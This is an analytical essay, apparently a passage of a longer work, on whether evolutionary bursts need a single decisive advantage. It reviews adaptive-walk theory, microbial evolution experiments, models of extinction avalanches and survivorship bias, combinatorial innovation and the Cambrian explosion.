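If the current sequence ranks *i*th, the next one to take over has an average rank of (i + 2)/4. A population in 50th place therefore jumps to 13th on average. Always choosing the best improvement would take it to first place, and choosing among the improvements at random would take it to 25th on average, so natural selection falls halfway between the two. Rokyta (2005) tested Orr's predictions on a small virus and found that they held after accounting for some kinds of mutation arising more often than others.

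Walks in this model are short, averaging 3.2 steps from 50th place and 2.4 from tenth. On average, the first step supplied at least 30% of the total gain in fitness, and the largest step at least 50%.

These figures are fair evidence for big wins, but the shares are high mainly because the steps are few. The average gains at the first, second and third steps differ by no more than a factor of two, although in any one walk the first step may be ten times as large as the second. If a walk has only three steps, one of them must supply a large part of the total, even if it is not unusually large. The shares also apply to a single stretch of DNA. If ten genes each went through such a walk and contributed equally, the largest step in each would supply about 5% of the total gain. Orr noted that single steps explain little of the progress in Fisher's model, but he suspected that this was partly an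 artefact, because a walk in that model never has a last step.

### When the optimum moves

All of these results assume that the optimum changes suddenly and then stays fixed while the population adapts towards it. Hanson objected to this assumption in 1998, and the later literature supports his objection. Orr wrote in 2002 that he was considering "a single environmental change", and that some of his results would become less relevant if conditions changed faster than the population could adapt. Kopp and Hermisson (2009), in *The Genetic Basis of Phenotypic Adaptation II*, observed that almost all earlier studies had assumed a sudden change, although real environments often change gradually.

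When the optimum for one trait moves at a steady speed, a mutation helps only if it does not overshoot too far. Its effect must be smaller than twice the gap between the population and the optimum. Suppose the best length for a leaf is now half a millimetre longer than the present length. Only mutations that lengthen the leaf by less than a millimetre will help. If the best length had jumped by 20 millimetres overnight, mutations of up to 40 millimetres would help. When the optimum moves slowly, the population closes the gap before such large mutations could become useful.

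Kopp and Hermisson found that the outcome depends largely on one quantity,

γ = v / (sΘω³),

where *v* is the speed of the optimum, *s* the strength of selection, Θ the rate at which the population produces new mutations, and ω the typical size of their effects. The quantity compares how fast the population needs to adapt with how fast it can. When γ is small, the population follows closely in small steps. When γ is large, the population lags behind and takes large ones.

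*Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) extended this to many traits at once. The exponential pattern disappeared, and steps of intermediate size became the most common, while very small and very large ones were rare. Organisms with more traits also took larger steps, the reverse of what happens with a fixed optimum. Helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the population waits longer for one, and by the time it arrives the gap to the optimum has grown enough for a large mutation to help. Extinction limits this effect, as many simulated populations died out when γ rose above about 0.1.

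The size of a step therefore depends on the environment as well as on the mutation, as Hanson granted. A large step at the start of a burst may be a sign of a large shock. The same mutation would have been useless if the same environmental change had come slowly.

### Walks in the laboratory

Experimenters who move microbes into a new medium change the environment suddenly and then keep it constant. Their experiments are therefore a fair test of Orr's models but provide little evidence about gradual environmental change.

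Orr cited a 2001 study in which Holder and Bull adapted two bacteria-infecting viruses to high temperature. One virus fixed five mutations, and the first appeared to supply about 75% of the total gain, well above the 46% that the simple formula gives for the largest of five steps. In the other virus, the first three mutations together supplied only half the gain. Orr thought these results supported his predictions only qualitatively, because the experiments had few replicates and selection was stronger than his theory assumes.

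*The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* (Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues, 2009) is strong because it had many replicates. The researchers began with one strain of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* that carried a mutation for resistance to a fungicide. Without the fungicide, the mutation reduced growth by about 46%. They let 118 lineages evolve without the fungicide for 800 generations, moving a small sample of each to a fresh plate every five days. The samples contained about 50,000 cell nuclei for roughly half the lineages and about 500 for the others. The researchers measured fitness by colony width.

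The walks were short, averaging 2.2 steps per lineage (2.4 with the large samples and 2.0 with the small ones), and each successive step tended to bring a smaller gain. In the large-sample lineages, fitness rose by 48% on average, and the first mutation contributed about 21 percentage points of that. Most lineages had stopped improving by generation 500. Schoustra and colleagues concluded that the gradualist view of evolution is incorrect, and that the first few mutations account for most of the adaptation when new mutations are scarce.

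This experiment is the best direct evidence that a burst of adaptation can consist of two or three large steps, but the count is probably too low. The researchers inferred each step from a rise in colony width rather than by sequencing the fungus, and checked the method by crossing some evolved strains with a strain that had the same resistance mutation. Colonies of the founding strain varied by about 6% around their average width, so a mutation that added 1% would have been very hard to detect. The fungus also started with a severe handicap, which left room for large gains.

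Schoustra and colleagues list experiments in which other organisms took more steps. Bacteria, yeast and a virus took three to six, and a virus in one experiment took 14. Fitness rose by about 364% in the 14-step experiment, which suggests that populations with more room to improve need more steps. By the formula, the largest of 14 steps would supply about 23% of the total gain.

In the fungus experiment, the first step was large in most lineages, but no particular mutation was indispensable, and a rival without the same lucky mutation could usually recover through another. Only five of the 118 lineages regained their sensitivity to the fungicide, which would have been the obvious repair. The others responded differently to various doses of the fungicide, which showed that they had recovered in a variety of ways.

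### Lenski's bacteria

The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Researchers have moved the populations to fresh glucose solution every day since, apart from some interruptions. They also freeze samples regularly so they can revive ancestors and compare them with their descendants.

In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that cell size in one population had increased in abrupt steps over 3,000 generations, with little change between them. The environment had stayed constant, so an outside shock could not have caused the steps. They attributed each step to a single rare beneficial mutation that swept through the population.

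Scientific American reported the objection that these jumps appear only because the researchers looked at such a fine time scale, and that the rise would look smoother with less frequent samples. Some arithmetic supports this. In a population of 30 million, a single mutant with a 10% advantage needs about 240 generations to make up half the total. Samples taken every 100 generations can show such a sweep as a step, while samples every 1,000 generations would merge several sweeps into a slope. The steps are real, but whether they count as bursts depends on the time scale.

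The link between one jump and one mutation was also inferred from the shape of the curve, since nobody had identified the mutations in 1996. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, later looked for just one of the mutations responsible for adaptation and larger cells in one of the populations. After sequencing became cheap, Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016), in *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*, analysed 264 complete genomes from the 12 populations. In the populations that kept their original mutation rate, most mutations that became fixed seem to have been beneficial. The bacteria therefore kept accumulating beneficial mutations long after the first conspicuous jumps.

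These bacteria do not exchange genes sexually, so two beneficial mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine. The lineages that carry them compete, and a good mutation may disappear because a better one arose elsewhere. Geneticists call this clonal interference. Other mutations spread because they are in the same cell as a successful one, which is called hitchhiking. When Lenski's group traced 42 mutations through 20,000 generations of one population, they found that several sometimes spread to the whole population together. A single sweep can thus contain several mutations, and we cannot tell from the timing alone which of them supplied the advantage.

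In the same population, two lineages lived side by side for more than 6,000 generations before one died out. Each did better when it was rare, so neither could quickly eliminate the other. The eventual winner collected many more beneficial mutations during that time, until the balance broke down. Someone who saw only the beginning and the end might suppose that it won because of one superior mutation.

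The most famous leap in the experiment came after more than 30,000 generations. The glucose solution also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot consume when oxygen is present. One of the 12 populations evolved the ability to consume it, and its numbers rose sharply. As *59,000 generations of bacteria, plus freezer* recounts, researchers wondered whether this took a single rare mutation or a series of changes over many generations. Zachary Blount, who worked with Lenski, went back to the frozen samples to find out.

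If one very rare mutation had been enough, cells from any period should have had the same small chance of producing citrate users. In 2008, Blount and his colleagues reported finding none among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among nine trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later generations did produce new citrate users, though still rarely, so some earlier mutation had evidently made the ability easier to evolve. Later work showed that the ability first appeared when a DNA rearrangement copied a gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is active in the presence of oxygen. At first this allowed only weak growth on citrate, and further mutations were necessary before the population grew rapidly.

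The leap therefore had at least three stages: a preparation invisible from outside, a weak first version and an improvement. The preparation comes close to what Hanson had called stored potential. Yudkowsky's picture of a breakthrough that leads to further gains also fits the later stages fairly well. But even this advantage did not decide the outcome at once, because bacteria that could not use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations.

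### What crosses reveal about natural differences

Laboratory populations adapt to simple conditions for a limited time. To learn how many genes contribute to differences in nature, geneticists cross two varieties that differ in a trait, such as height, and interbreed the offspring. The grandchildren inherit the two parental genomes in many combinations. If those with one variety's version of a stretch of DNA are consistently taller, that stretch probably affects height. Geneticists call it a quantitative trait locus and report how much of the variation in height among the grandchildren it explains.

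Orr used such studies in 1999 to argue against the assumption that adaptation always involves countless tiny changes. Insects of at least three orders, for instance, have evolved resistance to cyclodiene insecticides through the same change in the same gene. As few as five loci account for the striking differences in form between maize and its wild ancestor. These examples show that large steps occur, but in both cases people changed the conditions, and strong selection of that kind favours large steps.

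Kimberly Cooper (2024), in *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution*, draws on two much larger collections. One covers 1,950 loci that affect 662 plant traits. She reports that 83% of these loci each explain less than a fifth of the variation in their trait, and 55% less than a tenth. The other covers 1,034 loci in sticklebacks, small fish that have often adapted from the sea to fresh water, and the corresponding figures are 88% and 70%. Two stickleback genes with large and simple effects, *Eda* and *Pitx1*, have become textbook cases, but she points out that such genes are rare.

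The plant data come from Louthan and Kay (2011), in *Comparing the adaptive landscape across trait types*, who stressed the opposite point from Cooper. They found that 10.7% of the loci explain more than a fifth of the variation. That is somewhat fewer than Cooper's figures imply, but they considered it a high number because they were comparing the data with a model in which every gene has a minute effect. Cooper was comparing the data with stories in which one gene explains everything, and both were right to reject the view they were arguing against.

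Louthan and Kay also found larger effects in traits that respond to other living things, such as pollinators, diseases and plant-eating animals, than in traits that respond mainly to physical conditions. They had predicted this, reasoning that other species change quickly and unpredictably and so leave a plant far from its optimum more often. The finding agrees with the models of a moving optimum, though Louthan and Kay did not measure how fast the optimum had moved for either group of traits.

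Cooper notes that the distribution of effects closely matches Orr's exponential model, and she takes this to mean that small mutations explain most adaptation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because in an exponential distribution the 63% of steps that are smaller than average contribute only 26% of the total effect, while the 14% that are more than twice the average contribute 41%. The data are still strong evidence against a single step producing nearly all of the adaptation.

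The usual measure also overstates the importance of large loci, because the variation a locus causes grows with the square of its effect. Suppose that one locus makes a plant four centimetres taller and six others add one centimetre each. The first locus accounts for 40% of the ten-centimetre difference between the parent varieties. But if the loci are inherited independently and their effects simply add, it explains 73% of the genetic variation among the grandchildren.

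### Why small steps go missing

Studies with few animals or plants tend to miss small effects and to exaggerate those they find. Suppose that a locus explains 5% of the variation, and that studies' estimates scatter around this value with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If researchers report only loci with an estimate above 8%, about one study in six will detect this locus. The estimates from those studies will average 9.6%, almost double the true value, because only overestimates pass the threshold. A study of a trait with ten such loci would typically find only one or two of them, and would overstate their effects.

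Orr knew of this problem but argued that it was not serious in his main examples, because the fruit-fly studies used thousands of insects and a monkeyflower study used about 500 plants. This is a reasonable defence of those cases, but it leaves a second problem. A locus is a stretch of DNA that often contains many genes, so an apparently large effect may be the sum of several small ones that lie close together. Even a single gene may have changed in several steps.

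Cooper mainly criticizes explanations of very large differences between species, such as the loss of legs in snakes. Researchers took a stretch of mouse DNA that switches on an essential limb gene and replaced it with the snake version, and the mice developed severely shortened limbs. Others shortened the tails of mice by imitating a change in the human version of the gene *Tbxt*. The results led to headlines that scientists had found out why snakes have no legs and people have no tails. She puts some of the publicity about the gene *FOXP2* and human language in the same category.

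These experiments show that the altered DNA can disrupt a limb or a tail in a mouse, but not that the same alteration came first in history. Once a snake's ancestors no longer needed legs, selection stopped preserving the DNA that builds them, and hundreds of such sequences have since decayed. If a limb needs one of these sequences to grow, putting the decayed version into a mouse will damage the mouse's legs, whether the decay caused snakes to lose their legs or happened afterward. Fossils and embryos also indicate that snakes lost their limbs progressively.

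Her own claim, that most large differences have complex causes, is less secure than her criticism. Geneticists can cross only closely related varieties, and she acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the differences between distant groups arose in the same way. She thinks it unlikely that changes over millions of years would be simpler than those between neighbouring populations, which is plausible but untested. The test is also currently biased towards simple answers, because biologists usually accept a cause only after they have altered the DNA and seen the effect, and they can do this for at most three or four sequences acting together. They cannot yet use it to show that a difference took 50 mutations.

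## Can a burst appear without any exceptional advantage?

At least one beneficial mutation caused each jump in Lenski's flasks. Theorists have also built models in which bursts occur without an exceptional species, group or invention. These bursts arise from chains of effects between species, the luck of the groups that survive, or feedback in which growth speeds up further growth. They are real changes in pace, unlike the apparent bursts that gaps in the rock record can create from steady change.

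### Avalanches among species

In 1993 the physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen published a model of evolution with only two rules. As Newman and Palmer, in *Models of Extinction*, explain it, each species is well adapted to its present way of life. To reach another well-adapted form it must pass through worse ones, and the depth of this valley is its barrier to change. A computer places a fixed number of species in a ring and gives each a random number between 0 and 1, which stands for its lowest barrier. It then repeats two steps:

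1. Find the species with the lowest barrier, which will be the first to change, and give it a new random number.
2. Give its two neighbours new random numbers as well, because a change in one species alters the conditions for those that live with it.

Many descriptions of the model treat a low barrier as low fitness, so that the first step replaces the least fit species.

Suppose that five species have barriers of 0.72, 0.15, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.75. The second species changes, and the first three get new random barriers of 0.84, 0.70 and 0.31. The third species, which had the highest barrier, now has the lowest, so it changes next and disturbs the fourth.

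Because the computer always replaces the lowest number, low numbers gradually disappear. In a large ring, nearly all the numbers end up above about 0.667. From then on, a new number below this threshold leads to another replacement, which may produce more low numbers. This run of replacements ends when, by chance, no number is left below the threshold. Bak and Sneppen called such a run an avalanche.

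The quiet periods come from a further assumption, that the time a species needs to cross a barrier of height *B* is

t = t₀e^(B/T),

where t₀ sets the unit of time and *T* is small if mutations are rare. With *T* = 0.05, crossing a barrier of 0.70 takes about 22,000 times as long as crossing one of 0.20. An avalanche is therefore over quickly, and a long wait follows.

The sizes of the avalanches follow a power law, in which the frequency of size *s* is proportional to s^(−τ). Avalanches of 1,000 replacements are a tenth as common as avalanches of 100 if τ is 1, and a hundredth as common if τ is 2. Small and large avalanches come from the same rules, and the first replacement in a large one need not differ from the first in a small one. No species keeps an advantage permanently, because a neighbour's change can give it a new number at any time.

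### Do fossil extinctions follow the model?

Paczuski and Bak, in *Self-Organization of Complex Systems*, apply this reasoning to mass extinctions. They argue that the death of one species may cause the deaths of others until many are gone, so a mass extinction, like a large earthquake, may not need a large outside cause. Palaeontologists had assumed that it needs one, such as a meteorite or volcanic eruptions. As support, Paczuski and Bak cite the fossil record, in which the extinction rate seems to fluctuate in the same way on all time scales and the lifetimes of genera seem to follow a power law.

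Newman and Palmer reviewed the evidence at the end of the 1990s and found it much less decisive. Their main source was Jack Sepkoski's catalogue of marine families, which records how many disappeared in each of 77 geological stages. As predicted, the data show no break between mass extinctions and ordinary ones, which is what one would expect if a single process produced both. The sizes are compatible with a power law, but also with an exponential curve. If they follow a power law, the best estimate of the exponent τ is 2.0 ± 0.2, whereas the Bak–Sneppen model gives a value between 1 and 1.5. This mismatch does not quite refute the model, because the model contains changes of form but no extinctions, and linking its avalanches to extinctions requires an extra assumption.

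The other two patterns are also doubtful. The similarity across time scales was probably an artefact of the analysis method. The lifetimes of genera fit a power law only if one leaves out the shortest and longest, although there are reasons to distrust the data at both ends. Lifetimes can also follow a power law without avalanches. If the number of species in a genus goes up and down at random until it reaches zero, lifetimes will follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, close to the fossil estimate of about 1.7.

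Newman had also built a model in which species do not affect one another at all. Each has a random tolerance for stress. At every step the computer draws a stress level, replaces all species that cannot tolerate it with new ones, and gives a small fraction of the species new tolerances to represent evolution between crises. The sizes of the extinctions follow a power law with an exponent of 2.02, which agrees with the fossils better than the Bak–Sneppen model does, though Newman's model does worse on the lifetimes of genera. But a model by Amaral and Meyer, in which a species dies out when it has lost all its prey, gives 1.97. These opposite explanations fit the sizes equally well, so we cannot tell from the sizes which is right.

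Other evidence favours outside causes for the largest events. Raup and Boyajian found that extinctions in different groups of invertebrates tended to rise and fall together, which suggests a shared outside cause. But mass extinctions account for only about 35% of the families lost. For the remaining 65%, Newman and Palmer knew of no firm evidence favouring one cause over another. Chains of extinction could be common among these losses without standing out in the fossil record, because those that biologists have observed usually involve only a handful of species.

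The formula for waiting times is also open to doubt. Weisbuch calculated that the time to cross a valley does not grow exponentially with its depth. Bak replied that the time grows exponentially with the number of genes that must change, which may be enough for the model. Unless waiting times rise steeply in some such way, nothing in the model separates the avalanches in time, and the long quiet periods disappear.

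### The luck of the survivors

In the 1970s the palaeontologist David Raup, with Gould and others, used a computer to generate random family trees. At each step every lineage could split, die out or continue, with the same probabilities for all. Some groups in these trees flourished and others dwindled, although none was superior. Raup later applied such models to the origins of the major animal groups, in a 1983 paper that *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* calls an underappreciated classic.

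The palaeontologist Graham Budd and the statistician Richard Mann examined what happens if we look only at the groups that lasted. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, use a birth–death model, in which each species splits at a constant rate λ and dies out at a constant rate μ. Suppose that λ is 0.51 and μ is 0.50 per million years, and that many groups start with one species each. After *t* million years, the average number of species per group is

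N = e^((λ − μ)t),

which comes to e⁵, or about 148, after 500 million years. The probability that a group is still alive at that time is

s = (λ − μ) / (λ − μe^(−(λ − μ)t)) = 0.01 / (0.51 − 0.50 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.02.

About 98% of the groups have died out and add nothing to the average, so the surviving 2% must average about 7,500 species each. Every group had the same rates, but a biologist who studied one of the survivors might well ask what had made it so successful.

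A group in this model resembles a gambler with a slightly favourable coin, since the next event is a split with probability 0.505 and an extinction with probability 0.495. A gambler who starts with one chip has only a 2% chance of never going broke, but one with 100 chips has an 86% chance. Good luck at the beginning therefore improves a group's chance of survival far more than the same luck later.

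This is why the survivors' histories contain a burst. After ten million years, the average is 1.1 species across all groups, but about 11 among those that will last the full 500 million years. By then, 9% of all groups have at least five species, compared with 81% of the future survivors. The survivors' average grows at a rate of about 0.24 per million years during the first ten million years and 0.013 afterwards, slowing about eighteenfold even though the underlying rates never change.

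Budd and Mann call this early surge the "push of the past" and show that surviving groups initially split at the rate (2 − s)λ. The rate is higher at first because a group that has already split has two chances to leave living descendants, which nearly doubles its odds when survival is rare. In the example, the initial rate is 1.01 per million years. Extinction can't offset it at the very start, because losing the only species would end the group. The group therefore starts growing about 100 times as fast as the long-run difference between the splitting and extinction rates.

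Surviving groups with equal rates also end up with very unequal numbers of species. After 500 million years, there is about an 18% chance that one of two randomly chosen survivors has at least ten times as many species as the other. A lopsided outcome after a burst is therefore not good evidence that the larger group had an advantage the smaller one lacked.

Choosing large groups for study makes the problem worse. Pennell, Sarver and Harmon (2012), in *Trees of Unusual Size*, generated family trees with constant rates and found that unusually large ones tended to show an early burst. When extinction was low, every method they evaluated could falsely indicate a change of rate. Biologists prefer to study large groups, and even choosing a species at random favours them, because the group it belongs to is expected to be twice the average size, as Budd and Mann point out.

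Budd and Mann think the push of the past is large enough to matter in real groups. For placental mammals, using estimated rates of 0.7 for splitting and 0.6 for extinction, their model predicts that the observed rate of diversification fell from 1.4 to 0.1 per million years over five to ten million years. This closely matches an earlier reconstruction of how fast the mammals' form changed, in data where the rates of diversification and of change in form are correlated.

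However, this explanation depends on extinction, because without it every group would survive and there would be no push of the past. Most fossil species last only a few million years, and a broad estimate for marine invertebrates is 0.25 extinctions per species per million years, but the rates for particular groups are often uncertain. The model also counts species without describing their form, and attempts to link the two have had mixed results. *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* notes that the push of the past should shorten the early period for which we have no trilobite fossils. But the estimated rates were fairly even across the Cambrian, when trilobites first appear, so any return to the background rate must have been quick. A short period of rapid diversification remains possible.

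### New things from old ones

Technology can feed on itself, because inventors make new things by combining existing ones. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, turn this idea into a model in which any set of existing items may give rise to a new one. A set of *i* items does so at the rate Pαⁱ, where α is small, so a large set is less likely to yield anything than a small one. But the number of possible sets rises very fast. If there are *n* items, new ones appear at the total rate

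P((1 + α)ⁿ − 1).

In their main example, the process starts with 10 items, *P* is 1 and α is 0.01. The table shows values calculated from the formula, with time in arbitrary units.

| Items | New items per unit of time | Average time to reach this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 147 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 195 |
| 200 | 6.32 | 227 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 242 |

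The first 90 new items take about 195 units of time, and the next 900 take only 47. The number of items becomes infinite soon afterwards, at an average time of 241.73. α and *P* stay the same throughout, and later items are no better than earlier ones.

Steel and Hordijk's group also ran simulations in which each item can disappear, at a rate of 0.01. At that rate, expected gains and losses almost cancel out when there are ten items. All ten runs had the same rules and the same starting number of items, but seven exploded and three lost all their items. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterward. Early luck therefore matters here too, and someone who studied only the seven successful runs would see a rapid rise in all of them.

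Steel and colleagues then counted each item's descendants, meaning the items made from it directly or through others. A few items had a great many and most had few, although no item in the model combined more readily than any other. A historian who traced the later items back would find that some early ones had led to a large share of them, and might call those early items breakthroughs.

Growth cannot literally reach infinity, as it does in the model. The model also gives useful and useless combinations of the same size an equal chance, and assumes that inventors have access to everything that exists. Steel and colleagues compare it with rough counts of tools since the Stone Age and with world output over the past 2,000 years, but they claim only a qualitative fit. They acknowledge that outside changes, such as mass production and international transport, could have raised a low and constant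 rate of invention within a century or two and produced a similar curve. They think their model can account for such changes by treating them as combinations of earlier ideas. That may be right, but it makes the model harder to test against the rival explanation.

A lead can still be decisive under this kind of feedback. Suppose two isolated communities follow the same rules, one with 10 items and the other with 20. On average, the second will explode 67 time units before the first. None of its extra items is exceptional, but its modest head start may decide which community prevails. If the communities can copy each other's items, most of the difference disappears. The model therefore gives reason to doubt that one step supplied most of the change, but whether the leader prevailed depends on how freely ideas spread.

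Feedback with a delay can even produce a series of bursts. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, study a population that improves its surroundings, so that the number they can support depends on how large the population was some time ago. If *x* is the size of the population and τ now stands for the delay, their equation for a growing, competitive population is

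dx/dt = x − x² / (a + bx(t − τ)),

where *a* is the capacity that nature supplies and *b* measures how much the population adds to it. Take *a* = 0, *b* = 2, a starting size of 1 and a long delay. The population grows to nearly 2 and stops, because its surroundings can support no more. When the effects of that growth arrive, the limit rises to 4, and the population grows again until it reaches the new limit. The delay sets the length of the plateaus, and no new invention or outside event starts any of the rises. The weakness is that all the improvements take effect after exactly the same delay. Real delays vary, which would blur the steps.

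### Which observations would tell the cases apart?

These models show that a burst is weak evidence for a decisive advantage. In the birth–death example, 81% of the survivors had at least five species after ten million years. If we count that as a burst and replace the 0.6 in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule with 0.81, a burst raises the probability of a single decisive advantage only from 0.20 to about 0.22. The exact figure depends on the rates we chose, and nobody knows how often real bursts arise this way.

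The models do not rule out an exceptional advantage in any particular burst. A burst would still occur if we added a superior species to the birth–death model or an unusually useful item to the model of Steel and colleagues. The bacteria that evolved the ability to use citrate gained a large advantage, and their numbers also rose sharply. To choose between the explanations, we need observations for which they make different predictions.

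A group's extinct side branches offer the best test of whether its early burst was luck or the result of an inherited trait. If the burst was luck, only the line that led to the survivors should have split unusually fast, with the side branches diversifying at the ordinary rate, as Budd and Mann's model predicts. If an inherited trait caused the burst, the side branches that had the trait should have diversified quickly too. Small groups of the same age can help test whether a general change in conditions was responsible, because such a change should also have affected them. These comparisons require good estimates of extinction, which are hard to get from living species alone. *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models* supports adding fossils to the family trees.

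The order in which species die out is better evidence of an extinction's cause than the total number lost. A chain of effects should pass from species to species along food webs, while an outside shock should strike unconnected species at about the same time and may leave physical traces such as ash. Geological stages average 7.3 million years, which is far too long to show this order. Newman's stress model also predicts aftershocks, which are smaller extinctions following a large one, at intervals very different from those in the avalanche models. When Newman and Palmer wrote, nobody had seriously looked for aftershocks, and later theoretical work had raised doubts about whether real ecosystems would have them.

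Testing this for inventions would require a dated list of items and the earlier items that went into each. If combination alone drove the burst, the rate of invention should follow the size of the stock of existing items and should already have been rising slowly before the burst. Separate communities with stocks of similar size should speed up at similar times, even if their items differ. If one invention was decisive, growth should speed up soon after it arrives in the communities that adopt it, but not in otherwise similar communities that don't. Patent records might allow part of this test, and Steel and colleagues hoped to compare their counts of descendants with such data. Adoption dates alone would not show that the invention caused the speed-up, because communities with large stocks may also be the quickest to adopt new things.

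## Did the animal groups that flourished or took over win through one superior trait?

Biologists often attribute a very successful group's rise to one trait, such as the feathers of birds. They call a new trait a *key innovation* if they think it opened new ways of living and so caused the group to diversify. When one group declines while another rises, they may suspect *competitive replacement*, in which the second group outcompetes the first. Alternatively, something else may have removed the first group before the second expanded. To test for a key innovation or competitive replacement, researchers have to compare the successful group with its relatives or rivals.

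### Testing a key innovation

The usual test compares sister groups, the two lineages that descend from a single split and so have had equal time to produce species. If a trait helps a group produce more species, a group with the trait should have more species than a sister group without it. A single pair is weak evidence, because a trait with no effect would still turn up in the larger group about half the time. The test becomes informative when the trait has evolved independently many times, providing many pairs to compare.

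One of the best-supported cases concerns plants with latex or resin canals, which release a sticky fluid when an insect bites into them. In 1991 Brian Farrell, David Dussourd and Charles Mitter compared 16 groups of plants that had evolved canals independently with their sister groups. The group with canals had more species in 13 of the 16 pairs. If canals made no difference, the group with canals would have more species in 13 or more pairs only about 1.1% of the time. In the other three pairs it did not have more species, so even this trait improves a lineage's chances but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

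Many famous innovations evolved only once, so there is only one pair of groups to compare. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, a study of wasps, ants and bees, acknowledges this problem for several of its traits but defends the simple test as a first step. It adds that a negative result is hard to interpret, because a group may diversify only long after it gains the trait.

Timing can make it easier to test whether a trait caused a group to diversify. Wrasses and parrotfishes have a second set of jaws in the throat for processing food. *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification* predicts that if these jaws caused the fishes to diversify, the whole group should have diversified faster than comparable fishes, and any later speed-ups should be confined to small subgroups. Diversification should also have sped up again near the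 origin of parrotfishes, whose throat jaws form a kind of mill. If most of the species belong to young subgroups that arose long after the jaws did, the jaws are a weak explanation.

Jablonski lists throat jaws among the new traits that accompany extensive diversification in some groups but not in others. Flamingos and anteaters have striking adaptations but very few species, while other groups diversified without any new trait that biologists can identify. Even traits that should help immediately, such as the ability to generate body heat, appear in the fossil record long before the groups that have them become dominant or diverse.

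The result can also depend on which relatives are included. *Evolutionary radiations in the species-rich mountain genus Saxifraga L* examines two traits of saxifrages: growth in dense cushions and pores that secrete lime. Neither had a significant effect across the whole genus. When the researchers left out branches in which the traits are almost entirely absent, plants with either trait diversified much faster. The restriction was reasonable because one of the excluded branches had its own increase in diversification, which could mask the effect. But researchers who can choose which branches to include after seeing the tree have more chances to find a key innovation.

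A group may also look exceptional because its relatives did badly. If two sister groups each have 20 species and an extinction leaves one with four, the other now has five times as many species as its sister, although it has not changed. In *Elevated Extinction Rates as a Trigger for Diversification Rate Shifts*, Brocklehurst, Ruta and colleagues (2015) considered extinction as a trigger for shifts in diversification rate among early land vertebrates. They call the evidence linking such shifts to key innovations circumstantial.

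In 2017 the evolutionary biologist Daniel Rabosky made a more basic criticism, arguing that researchers should not use differences in diversification rate to test for key innovations at all. In his view, a key innovation lets a lineage deal with its environment in a fundamentally different way, and so adds to the total number of species in the larger group it belongs to. The lineage need not diversify faster than its sister group. For example, if one lineage of a land animal evolved flippers and produced 100 species in the sea while its sister group produced 300 on land, the flippers would fail the usual test, even though none of the species in the sea would exist without them. This definition is closer to what people mean by an innovation, but it is harder to apply because researchers have to estimate how many species would exist had the trait never evolved. It also makes a key innovation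 less like a decisive advantage, since the animals with flippers did not outcompete any other group.

### The Cambrian explosion

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. More than 100 living phyla and classes, which are among the largest divisions of the animal kingdom, first appear in its rocks, and only a handful appear earlier. Smith and Harper (2013), in *Causes of the Cambrian Explosion*, estimate that this event lasted about 25 million years. That is 25 million generations for animals that breed once a year, so the speed alone does not require any single large step.

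Researchers had proposed at least thirty explanations for the Cambrian explosion in the preceding decade, from bursts of star formation in the Milky Way to a reorganisation of animal genomes, and presented most of them as the principal cause. In the Geology Bites interview *Paul Smith on the Cambrian Explosion*, Smith said that these single causes almost always came from within one discipline. Astrophysicists, for example, favoured astronomical causes.

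Oxygen is a popular candidate because animals need it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report that the least demanding animals need about 0.1% to 1% of the present level. Some estimates suggest that the atmosphere passed that level hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, while others suggest that oxygen stayed near or below that level until shortly before animals appeared. More oxygen may not always have helped. In one experiment, clusters of yeast cells grown for many generations became much larger without oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. Mills and colleagues doubt that this applies directly to animals, because their ancestors probably had whip-like structures that could drive water and its oxygen through a colony.

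*Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation* (2025) gives oxygen a smaller role. In early Cambrian Siberia, the number of species and the size of individual animals increased at the same times as reefs spread over the shallow sea floor. Oxygen levels were low but changing. A rise could have let existing groups expand, but it would not explain why new groups arose or why animals evolved skeletons or segmented bodies.

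The zoologist Andrew Parker proposed that the first eyes set off the Cambrian explosion by allowing predators to hunt by sight. But eyes are a poor candidate for a decisive advantage. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, though many of these origins came later. A predator that had eyes first may not keep its lead if its prey and rivals can evolve them too.

Other biologists point to the genes that control how embryos develop. *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?* argues that no change in the environment could have produced complex animals without the right genes, and that extra copies of homeobox genes, which help to lay out the body, made new forms possible. This is a sound argument that the genes were necessary. But *At the Origin of Animals* notes that many key developmental genes are much older than biologists had expected, so their origin cannot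 explain why the explosion happened when it did. Smith and Harper raise the same objection to the proposal that the cause was a gut that allowed animals to eat large food items, since its supporters date the gut to about 650 million years ago, more than 100 million years before the explosion.

Predation fits the timing better. Many groups acquired hard parts at nearly the same time, some for attack and others for defence, and built them from two families of minerals. This looks like an arms race, in which each improvement in one group puts pressure on others to evolve a response. So predation may have been a major cause of the burst without giving any one group a lasting advantage.

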